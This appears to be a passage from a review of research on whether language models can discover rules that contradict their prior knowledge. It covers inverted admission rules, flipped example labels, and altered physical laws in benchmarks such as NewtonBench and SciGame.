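Here $\gamma_k$, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief at that step, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error. $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, describes how useful the step's question is. It is positive for a useful question, which shrinks the old error, and negative for a misleading one, which makes the error grow. A strong prior could plausibly make $\alpha_k$ negative in the admission test, if the model kept asking which achievements got applicants in when the college was rewarding failure.

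They argue that the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. That needs an extra assumption. If the step size stays the same and the questions get neither better nor worse, the expected squared error follows

$$E_k = \rho E_{k-1} + c,$$

where $\rho$ and $c$ are positive constants. Such a sequence can fall towards a limit or rise, but it can't fall and then rise. For extra reasoning to help at first and hurt later, something has to change along the way, such as the quality of the questions. The sorted errors also give little support to length as the main problem: less than 8% of the failures came from stopping too early or too late.

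The games don't settle whether reasoning helps with inverted rules. Most of the special rules were unfamiliar additions, so they had no matched rules of the same form, and some were harder to describe. The pairs of models also differed in more than reasoning. Jin and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with a far smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

They did find that better-organised reasoning helped. They told the models to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases, gave them worked examples without arithmetic, and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models then did better in most games than those without extended reasoning. Checking each proposed rule could be especially useful when the real rule is inverted, because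 the familiar hypothesis would fail.

Sun and Saparov's results are more favourable to reasoning models. GPT-5.4 and o3 consistently beat Llama 3 70B on the invented concepts, and a prompt that gave more help with reasoning usually raised scores further. But GPT-5.4 and o3 are also newer and generally more capable than Llama 3, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Because the names were invented, the models also had no misleading prior to overcome. The three studies suggest that reasoning can help a model find a rule, but they give little reason to think it will correct a wrong expectation.

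### Newer models and newly planted mechanisms

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test much newer models on mechanisms that researchers planted in realistic data. Neither inverts common expectations, but both give a better idea of where current models fail.

The first is OpenHypBench, which *Searching for What Matters* introduced. It keeps the variable names and typical values of public datasets about health, finance, education, shopping and the census, but replaces the relationships between the variables with new ones. Its 15 tasks contain 351 planted mechanisms in total, and each task has between one and ten million rows. The models get a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and have to find what affects that outcome. A program then changes the variables in the simulated world to test each hypothesis.

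All the language-model methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best, an agent called HypAgent, recovered 51% of the planted mechanisms, and 47% of its distinct hypotheses were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.49. The next best, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored 0.35.

HypAgent used the data: its F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.15 without the step that runs code on the full table to work out when an effect applies and how large it is. Even with that step, it missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of them, it had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. Similarly, the four older models in HypoBench found nearly all the features but described many of the effects badly.

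Two of the benchmark's seven families of mechanisms involve a reversal. In 71 *interaction reversals*, one variable changes the direction of another's effect. For example, a discount might increase sales to new customers but reduce sales to regular ones. In 47 *Simpson's reversals*, the overall trend points the opposite way from the trend within each group. Tutored students, for instance, might get lower marks overall because weaker students seek tutoring, even though tutoring raises marks among students of similar ability. A model that uses only the overall trend will infer that tutoring lowers marks. Simpson's reversals were difficult for all the methods, while results on interaction reversals varied more.

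These reversals are very different from an inverted admission rule. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms, and its instructions required them to be plausible for the subject. In the tutoring example, most people would expect the true effect, but the overall trend in the data is misleading. A model could therefore get the direction right by trusting its prior over a simple correlation, so low scores on Simpson's reversals are poor evidence that priors mislead models. If two Claude models share expectations, using one to propose the mechanisms might even help the other find them.

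The other benchmark, MechHypoBench, gives models fewer familiar names to rely on. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) took mechanisms from 244 scientific papers and used them to generate outcomes for conditions in 150 unrelated real datasets. They replaced source-specific terms so that names would not mislead a model or prompt it to recall a published explanation. The task descriptions still explain each variable's role.

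Xie and colleagues scored each hypothesis by giving it to a separate model that had not seen the data. That model used the hypothesis to predict whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Here, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 worked as agents that could run code.

| Hypothesis used for the predictions | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
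|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty using a simple baseline that considers each variable's overall trend separately. The baseline gets seven to nine of ten comparisons right on an easy task and at most four on a hard one. GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.6% right on easy tasks, less than the baseline, although the baseline has an advantage there because its own results were used to classify the tasks as easy. On hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the baseline.

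Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower on hard tasks than a mismatched mechanism did, but its score may understate the quality of its hypotheses, because Xie and colleagues scored tasks with no valid answer as if there were no hypothesis. Between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks had no valid answer, depending on the model and agent program.

The models also overlooked useful evidence. On 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a summary of how the outcome varied across conditions. The model could have calculated everything in the summary from the data, yet the summary raised its score by 10 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the same amount. Telling the models to keep careful records of their own findings added only about 2 points.

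Even models from 2026 can miss a pattern in data when familiar names are mostly absent, so a low score on an inverted rule might come from the same difficulty rather than from prior beliefs. Neither MechHypoBench nor OpenHypBench can separate these two causes, because neither has matched and inverted versions of the same task. The evidence for the inversion gap in college admission still comes from the four older models.

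## What changes when the examples are mislabelled or removed

The admission tests used invented records about a single subject. Liu, Yu and He used real data and changed the examples that the model read before writing its hypotheses. In four of their five tasks, the hypotheses had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones, unhealthy online comments from healthy ones, and chest X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't. In the fifth, they had to predict when an image model would report an object that isn't in the picture. The two classes in each task were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

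GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses for each task. In a separate prompt, it used a hypothesis to classify new cases, and its accuracy was the hypothesis's score.

### Removing the examples

Liu, Yu and He compared three methods. In simple prompting, GPT-4o reads 30 labelled examples and writes its hypotheses in one step. Iterative refinement adds three rounds in which a program ranks the hypotheses by their accuracy on other labelled cases and GPT-4o tries to improve the best ones. The third method is HypoGeniC, run here with 50 examples and a bank of only five hypotheses. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

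| Method | Best hypothesis, no examples | Best hypothesis, with examples | Average hypothesis, no examples | Average hypothesis, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

Two other models gave similar results with simple prompting. The best hypotheses from Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them, and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 64.40% and 64.08%. On Reddit posts and X-rays, GPT-4o was no more accurate with 100 examples than with 10.

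Hypotheses written with and without examples could be almost identical. GPT-4o wrote that genuine hotel reviews often mention both good and bad aspects of the stay, whether or not it had reviews to read. Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses on three of the tasks and slightly preferred those written without examples. For hotel reviews, they chose the hypothesis written without examples 43.0% of the time and the one written with examples 34.1% of the time, and otherwise found it hard to tell.

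In the rows for iterative refinement and HypoGeniC, even the versions "without examples" used labelled data to rank the hypotheses, though GPT-4o never saw the examples. Refinement without examples raised the average hypothesis from 62.12% to 66.76%, so the labels were useful for choosing between hypotheses. But GPT-4o didn't seem to need to read examples while writing hypotheses.

### Flipping the labels

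Correct examples may agree with GPT-4o's prior, so Liu, Yu and He also flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt, but still scored the hypotheses on correctly labelled cases. A model that followed the flipped examples would therefore do worse than guessing. For instance, the exact opposite of a hypothesis that is right 68.56% of the time is right only 31.44% of the time. An unchanged score means the flipped examples had little effect.

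Flipping the examples' labels lowered the scores only slightly. When the prompt listed the examples in two groups, one for each class, the best hypothesis's accuracy fell from 68.56% to 65.15%. When each example had its label beside it, accuracy fell from 67.88% to 67.49%.

However, the score for the best of five hypotheses can stay high even if only one keeps to the usual rule, so the average score is more informative. With grouped examples, the average fell from 62.72% to 59.96%. A complete reversal would have lowered it to 37.28%, so GPT-4o's hypotheses moved about 11% of the way towards a full reversal. With a label beside each example, they moved about 3% of the way.

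Liu, Yu and He also tried random labels, only positive-class examples, and only negative-class examples. Most results stayed within 3 percentage points of the accuracy without any examples. The largest difference was a drop of about 4.5 points, with flipped labels on hotel reviews.

Whether 30 flipped examples should have led GPT-4o to reverse a hypothesis depends on how accurate the hypothesis is and how strong the prior is. If a hypothesis is right 68.6% of the time, each example shifts the odds between it and its exact opposite by a factor of about 2.2, towards whichever the example fits. Among 30 flipped examples, about 11 more should fit the opposite than the original, which gives odds of roughly 6,000 to 1 for the opposite. That would easily overturn the illustrative prior of 95 to 1 from the admission example. But a typical hypothesis is right only 62.7% of the time. The same calculation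 then gives about 50 to 1, so a good reasoner with a 95 to 1 prior would narrowly keep the original.

GPT-4o might also be right to keep its hypothesis because someone may have mislabelled the examples. If a set of X-rays suggests that clear lungs are a sign of pneumonia, a labelling mistake is much more likely than a mistake in medicine. But a college could have a strange admission rule, so the inverted admission task is a fairer test of whether a model can learn something unexpected.

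A small experiment on sentiment suggests that GPT-4o detects mislabelled examples. Liu, Yu and He gave it six texts labelled positive, up to five of which were negative. They asked for a hypothesis about positive sentiment and for the examples that supported it, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. GPT-4o consistently left out the negative texts. When only one of the six was positive, it listed about one positive example on average. Liu, Yu and He interpret this as evidence that the model relies on its prior and often ignores the examples. But GPT-4o must have processed the examples to pick out the one that fitted. Rejecting the others was also reasonable, since "positive" has a fixed meaning that six examples can't change.

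### When the same accuracy hides different predictions

Two hypotheses can have similar accuracy but be right about different cases. To check for this, Liu, Yu and He compared predictions made with hypotheses from correct labels and predictions made with hypotheses from flipped labels. The *adverse correction rate* (ACR) is the share of originally right predictions that became wrong after the flip. The *beneficial correction rate* (BCR) is the share of originally wrong predictions that became right. If $A$ is the original accuracy, the accuracy after the flip is

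$$A_{\text{flipped}} = A\,(1-\text{ACR}) + (1-A)\,\text{BCR}.$$

Suppose a model classifies 200 reviews and gets 130 right. After the flip, 45 of those become wrong and 35 of the other 70 become right, so the ACR is 0.35 and the BCR is 0.5. Accuracy falls only from 65% to 60%, but 80 of the 200 predictions have changed.

Something like this happened with the hotel reviews, where flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions. Few predictions changed on the other four tasks. GPT-4o may have a weaker prior about hotel reviews, since without any hypothesis it classified only 51.4% of them correctly, the lowest accuracy of the five tasks. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, because two sets of hypotheses from correct labels would disagree on some reviews too. Liu, Yu and He don't report how often that happens.

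### The prior of the model that applies the hypothesis

GPT-4o both wrote the hypotheses and used them to classify X-rays. If it ignored the hypotheses and relied on its own knowledge, they would all score about the same. Removing the examples or flipping their labels would then seem harmless, even if it made the hypotheses worse.

Liu, Yu and He checked for this in three ways. They first had GPT-4o classify the cases without a hypothesis. It did worse than with the best hypothesis on all five tasks, by 21.6 points on X-rays and 17.6 on hotel reviews. The difference was only 3.9 points on unhealthy comments, so much of GPT-4o's performance on that task may have come from its own knowledge.

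They then removed the task from the prompt and asked only whether a text or image matched a given pattern. The best hypotheses averaged 66.9% without examples and 66.0% with them, so the main result held. Examples made a larger difference in some cases, raising accuracy by 5.2 points on X-rays and lowering it by 5.6 on the image model's errors.

When given irrelevant hypotheses, such as that genuine reviews mention animals and musical instruments, GPT-4o was about 50% accurate. With misleading ones, its accuracy was between 41.6% and 48.2%. GPT-4o must have been using the hypotheses, because otherwise its own knowledge would have kept accuracy higher on at least some tasks.

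These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o's prior explains the result for removed examples, but they are less convincing for flipped labels. GPT-4o might not fully follow a reversed hypothesis, which would make the effect of flipping look smaller than it was. The prompt without the task would have been a good test of this, but Liu, Yu and He used it only on hypotheses from correct labels or from no examples.

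### Why data helped in HypoBench

Data made a much bigger difference on the seven real-world tasks in HypoBench. Three involve detecting fake hotel reviews, AI-written stories and signs of mental stress. The other four involve predicting which arguments persuade, which headlines get clicks, which tweets get shared and which papers get cited. Liu and colleagues tested the hypotheses on cases from a different source than the examples, such as hotel reviews from other cities. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks.

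| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis and no examples | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| Zero-shot generation | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Simple prompting, 10 examples | 66.1% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| HypoGeniC, 200 examples | 71.2% | 77.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| HypoGeniC with research literature | 75.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% |

HypoGeniC beat zero-shot generation by between 7 and 14 points, while Liu, Yu and He found no benefit from examples with any method.

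The number of examples doesn't explain the difference in simple prompting. HypoBench used only 10, which were enough to raise Qwen's accuracy by 11 points, while Liu, Yu and He used 30.

The choice of tasks is a better explanation. In Liu, Yu and He's tasks, GPT-4o's prior already supplied good hypotheses. The model averaged 58.3% without a hypothesis and 66.3% when it applied all five of its zero-shot hypotheses together. In HypoBench, zero-shot hypotheses raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than a point and lowered Llama's by 4 points. Examples can help more when a model's prior provides few useful hypotheses. But the two studies used different models, so the tasks may not be the full explanation.

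Repeated updating also seems to matter, but how much depends on the model. Most of Qwen's improvement came from simple prompting, which involves no updating. DeepSeek did slightly worse with simple prompting than with no examples, and its whole improvement came with HypoGeniC. For Qwen, iterative refinement scored 4 points lower than simple prompting, so updating doesn't always help.

Hotel reviews are the one task that both studies used, but Liu and colleagues report only averages over all seven tasks. Updating the bank helped on these reviews in Zhou and colleagues' original tests. But in Liu, Yu and He's experiment, HypoGeniC with examples scored 62.4% on them, compared with 68.5% for simple prompting. Their smaller bank and 50 examples may not have been enough for the algorithm to work well.

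The comparisons also measure different things. Zero-shot generation in HypoBench uses no labelled data, while HypoGeniC uses labels both to write hypotheses and to select among them. Liu, Yu and He used labels to select hypotheses in both versions and removed only the examples in the prompt. Some of the benefit in HypoBench could therefore come from better selection. Selection can't explain Qwen's 11-point gain from simple prompting, though, so at least that model wrote better hypotheses after reading examples.

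For the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues added summaries of research papers about each task. This raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points for three of the models but only 0.2 points for Qwen. Using the literature without data gave 59.3% to 62.5% accuracy, no better than zero-shot generation. The combined method also put the hypotheses through six rounds of refinement, so the papers may not account for all of the gain.

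These accuracies also depend on which model applies the hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini's best set of hypotheses scored 75.3% when GPT-4o-mini applied it but 64.5% when Llama did. A model's hypotheses may omit details that the model can fill in when it applies them.

### Flipped labels in classification

Researchers had been flipping labels in studies of *in-context learning* for some time before anyone tried it with hypothesis generation. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. The model reads labelled examples and then labels a new case, without having to write down a rule.

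In 2022, Min and colleagues found that randomly labelling the examples barely reduced accuracy. Models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn the possible labels and the answer format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports much the same for audio models, except in speech transcription, where there is no short list of labels to learn. Relying on a prior is sensible when the labels are random and contain no pattern, but flipped labels contain a consistent pattern that the model could follow instead.

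In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 examples of each class. They scored predictions against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their predictions. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. Google's largest PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes models rely more on their priors. This may apply to GPT-4o, which is also instruction-tuned.

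*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the lost ability to follow flipped labels by training models on examples with arbitrary labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models could do much better than chance on flipped labels but stopped improving before fully overcoming their priors. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, but treated this as a weakness because bad data can mislead them more easily.

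Most newer results still show an effect of model size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared how strongly a label's usual meaning and the flipped examples influenced a model's answer. The two had about equal influence in a model with 0.6 billion parameters (a meaning-to-examples ratio of 1.03), while the examples had more influence in one with 8 billion (0.73). However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks.

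Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels from examples. The main evidence is that no prediction matched both the true label and the flipped one, but none could, because the two labels always differ. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one sentiment task was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correct examples, so it followed the flipped labels about half the time. Its accuracy on sentiment fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so more examples might have changed its answers further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly found that a model needed many more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

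Examples can influence a model's answers more than instructions do. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave models written definitions of political categories, such as types of protest, but attached each definition to a different category's name. When the examples in the prompt used the original names, Mistral-7B almost never followed the new definitions, scoring 0.021 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the examples used the new names, it scored 0.485 to 0.704. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B also scored higher when the examples used the new names.

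Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found a large benefit from unusual but correctly labelled examples. They edited images to contradict expectations, for instance by giving a peacock three legs, and asked models what the images showed. After 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, was 27.2 points more accurate on the edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved much less. In the leg-counting task, however, the largest model became 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary animals. These models are more recent than GPT-4o, but none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

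Large models follow flipped labels when they classify, but GPT-4o mostly ignored them when it wrote hypotheses. One likely reason is that a model can classify without working out a rule, by finding the examples most similar to the new case and copying their label. Mishra and colleagues wrote a simple program that does exactly this. On two of their three datasets, it achieved between 74% and 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from reading the examples. A model that copies labels this way will follow flipped ones too, even if it couldn't describe the pattern behind them.

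Examples from a single class also affect classification and hypothesis generation differently. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that small models' classification collapsed when every example had the same label. GPT-4o's hypotheses were about as accurate with examples from one class as with no examples. A model can fail at classification by copying the only label it sees, but to write a hypothesis it has to describe what members of the class have in common, which it can do from its prior.

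## Altered scientific laws as a test of the same question

A changed law of physics would be more surprising than a strange college admission rule or a mislabeled review. Newton's law of gravity appears in countless textbooks, always with the same formula, so a model's prior about gravity is probably stronger than its prior about grades, and certainly more exact. Since 2025, several groups have changed such laws in simulated worlds and asked models to find the new ones.

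### How to alter a law

Newton's law gives the attraction between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give an example of an altered version:

$$F = \frac{G' m_1 m_2}{r^{1.5}}.$$

A *counterfactual law* is a scientific law that researchers have altered for a simulated world. In one such law, doubling the distance divides the force by only about 2.8, instead of by 4 as in the real world.

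An altered law of gravity contradicts a model's prior less completely than a rule that a college admits students for failing maths. Masses still attract each other, and the force still weakens with distance. A model that relied on the textbook law would get the direction of every effect right and only the numbers wrong, so the score has to depend on the exact formula or its predictions.

The gravity example comes from *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that later work copied. It has 324 tasks, made by altering laws from 12 areas of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of system complexity. The simplest systems contain only the altered law. The others also contain known equations,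 so the model has to work out the altered law from the behaviour of the whole system.

Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could discover altered laws, but that this ability dropped steeply as the systems became more complex and was very sensitive to noise. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of leading models at roughly 30% on NewtonBench's complex tasks and notes that slight noise halved performance. Giving the more capable models a tool for running code could make them worse, because they stopped experimenting too early and settled for a formula that was good enough.

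A model can fail on an altered law because it falls back on the textbook formula or because it settles for a good-enough one. A low score on an altered law is therefore evidence of a misleading prior only if the model does better on the original law under the same conditions.

### Worlds with unfamiliar physics

Wiemann and colleagues argue that NewtonBench leaves out much of what makes discovery hard, because it changes the numbers in a law but keeps the general type of formula. They built 22 simulated worlds with stranger physics. In some, the force fades much faster than gravity does. In others, it reverses periodically, or invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions and velocities. After a limited number of rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.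 The model passes if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variation in their paths and a judge model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

With five attempts per world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. With one attempt, they passed 26.4% and 21.7%. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1% with five attempts. The two best models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or extra dimensions.

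GPT-5.5 mostly failed because it never considered the right kind of law. It predicted the particles' paths more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 did, but it tended to settle on a formula early and then adjust the numbers in it. A model in the admission test that never proposes the F rule fails in a similar way. But someone with no expectations about physics would also struggle to think of an extra dimension, so these failures don't show that knowing familiar laws kept GPT-5.5 from finding the right one.

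Zhang looked for familiar laws more directly, using observations in everyday language. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read 10 to 12 descriptions of events in an unfamiliar world. They wrote rules to explain the events, restated the rules precisely and used them to predict new cases. Each model did this five times per world, and an attempt passed only if it passed every stage.

In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration ($F = mv$ instead of $F = ma$), so a block stops as soon as the pulling stops. Six of the 15 attempts passed. Gemini failed to infer the rules in four of its five attempts, and Zhang reports that it went back to $F = ma$ each time. But three of those four attempts passed the prediction stage, so Gemini can't have gone back completely to ordinary physics. GPT-5.5 stated the right rules every time and failed three attempts only because its lists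 of rules were badly organised.

The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier objects fall faster. Again, six of 15 attempts passed, and most failures came from models bringing in later ideas such as density. Zhang's test banned a list of modern terms, and a model could fail even for mentioning one to say that it didn't apply.

In the third world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the speed of a spinning top. No attempt passed. None of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang found that the models typically named the right kind of decay but then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics, most often by applying the 1% loss to energy. For example, a spring that swings 10 cm at first should swing 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If its energy shrank by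 1% a second instead, it would still swing about 6 cm, because a spring's energy depends on the square of that distance.

These wrong numbers are good evidence that a familiar relation can displace one the model has just inferred. They also show that a model can describe a new rule correctly and still not use it. But Zhang's three worlds have no counterparts with ordinary physics, so they can't be used to measure an inversion gap.

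### Pairing each altered law with its original

According to Zhao and colleagues, few benchmarks had compared original and altered laws on the same task. Their benchmark SciGame, from October 2026, makes this comparison for 44 laws. Twenty are historical laws, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's law of orbits. The other 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the tested models' training data ends.

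The original and altered versions of a law have the same inputs, ranges and measurements, and differ only in the formula that produces the results. Zhao and colleagues also tried each formula on data from the other version and confirmed that it failed, so a model can't succeed in the altered world with the original law.

For example, the time a real pendulum takes to swing back and forth is proportional to the square root of its length and doesn't depend on its mass. SciGame lists three changes to this law. The first makes the time proportional to the mass to the power of 0.25, so a pendulum with 16 times the mass takes twice as long. The second is a nonlinear transformation, and the third makes length and mass interact.

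Zhao and colleagues set two kinds of task. In *Discovery*, the model has to find the formula unaided. In *Identification*, it gets both formulas, combined into one:

$$G(x; s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x).$$

Here $g$ is the original law and $g'$ the altered one. The simulator sets $s$ to 0 or 1 and doesn't reveal which. If an observation $y$ comes from inputs where the two laws disagree, the model can solve for $s$:

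$$s = \frac{y - g(x)}{g'(x) - g(x)}.$$

One good observation is therefore enough to choose between the formulas.

Each task can be run with no observations, with a fixed set chosen in advance (four in the main results), or with experiments that the model chooses. When the model chooses the experiments, it must state at least two hypotheses, give its confidence in each, and predict each result before receiving it. It submits a formula once its confidence in one hypothesis is high enough.

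A good reasoner has little reason to keep the textbook law in these tasks. The instructions say that the world may differ from familiar laws. SciGame's measurements also contain no random error, so one observation that clearly disagrees with the textbook formula rules it out. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) instead has models explore scenes freely, most of them with one altered law.

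### How SciGame scores a formula

Zhao and colleagues test the submitted formula on inputs that the model hasn't seen. If the true value is $y$ and the model predicts $\hat{y}$, the error is

$$e = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{\delta + \lambda\,|y|}.$$

The denominator is the largest error the benchmark tolerates, made up of a fixed amount $\delta$ for each kind of measurement and a share $\lambda$ of the true value. The *prediction score* is

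$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{e}},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over all predictions. Perfect predictions score 1. If every prediction is exactly at the limit of what is tolerated, the score is 0.5.

Suppose the true swing time is 2.00 seconds and the benchmark's tolerance is 0.03 seconds. A prediction of 2.06 seconds is off by twice the tolerance, so its error is 2. A formula that is always this far off scores one third.

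The *success rate* is stricter than the prediction score because a single bad prediction makes the run fail. *Weak success* means every prediction is within tolerance. If nine predictions are perfect and the tenth has an error of 5, the prediction score is still 0.67, but the run fails. *Strict success* also requires the submitted formula to match the true one exactly. A judge model separately scores the written explanation, which can be good even when the formula is wrong.

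### Choosing a law and finding one

The table gives strict success on the 20 historical laws with four fixed observations. Each figure covers 60 runs, three for each law.

| Model | Choosing, original | Choosing, altered | Finding, original | Finding, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
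| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7% | 38.3% | 48.3% | 0% |
| K2-Horizon | 78.3% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0% |

The four strongest models had almost no trouble choosing an unfamiliar law. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on original and altered laws. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than Sol, but its predictions were within tolerance in every run. It seems to have lost points only because its formulas didn't match the true ones exactly.

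The other five models had inversion gaps of between 35 and 50 percentage points, even though the task included the altered formula. These gaps are better evidence of a misleading prior than most of the results on inverted admission rules, because the models didn't have to think of the unexpected rule themselves. With no observations, DeepSeek was within tolerance on 95.0% of the original laws and none of the altered ones, so it clearly favoured the original. But the gaps have two other possible explanations. The original law always corresponds to $s = 0$, so a model that tends to leave a parameter at zero would appear to prefer the familiar law. Altered formulas are also often longer, which makes arithmetic mistakes more likely.

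But when the nine models had to find the law unaided, they found none of the altered historical laws exactly in 540 runs. Yet GPT-6 Astra found 66.7% of the original laws with the same number of observations, and it wrote 36.7% of them correctly with no observations.

Strong models seem able to choose an unfamiliar law but not to produce one. That would fit the earlier possibility that models never generate the right rule. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered relations.

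### Whether four observations were enough

Four observations may not be enough to determine an altered law, however good the reasoner. Suppose a model already suspects that a pendulum's swing time depends on powers of its length $L$ and mass $m$, with some interaction between them:

$$T = c\,L^a m^b\,(1 + k L m).$$

This illustrative formula has four unknown constants. Four observations can fix their values but leave none to check the formula, and many other formulas with four constants would fit equally well. For a real pendulum, the model's prior supplies the values $a = 0.5$ and $b = k = 0$, and the model can calculate $c$ from the strength of gravity on Earth. A model with this prior therefore has little left to infer from observations of the original law, while someone with no prior would do badly on both the original and altered laws.

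If too little data was the problem, letting models run more experiments should help. The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's results for finding the law unaided, with weak success first and strict success second.

| Evidence | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 56.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% | 23.6% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Four fixed observations | 100% / 66.7% | 20.0% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 41.7% / 9.7% |
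| Self-chosen experiments | 100% / 63.3% | 95.0% / 1.7% | 100% / 19.4% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

When Astra chose its own experiments, its weak success rate on altered historical laws rose from 20.0% to 95.0% (57 of 60 runs). The original formula fails on data from the altered world, so a weak success means that the model gave up the textbook law. Astra wrote the altered law exactly in only one of those 57 runs.

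So the strongest model's prior didn't stop it from predicting what happened in the altered world, but the model couldn't express the law behind it. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials instead of forming hypotheses from physical intuition. A polynomial can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range, but it doesn't show that the swing time depends on the mass to the power of 0.25.

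The strict standard also exaggerates the failure, because it rejects some formulas that a physicist might accept as correct for practical purposes. Even on the original historical laws, where all of Astra's predictions were within tolerance, about a third of its formulas didn't count as exact. This strictness can't explain a fall from 63.3% to 1.7%, however.

Other models gained less from choosing their own experiments. Weak success on altered historical laws was 85.0% for GPT-5.5, 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 35.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and below 30% for the rest. The weaker models also did worse on the original laws when they chose their own experiments, so part of their difficulty was with experimenting itself. DeepSeek's weak success on the original laws fell from 86.7% with four fixed observations to 48.3% with its own experiments. The procedure may also have lowered their scores, since a run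 fails automatically if the model submits a formula before reporting enough confidence in it.

It is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures came from priors. Zhao and colleagues sorted failures into six categories, such as incorrect relations and parameter errors, but none separates a model that fell back on the textbook law from one that wrote some other wrong formula. About half of the failures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were incorrect relations. Astra's largest group, at 48%, was failures to recover the exact equation.

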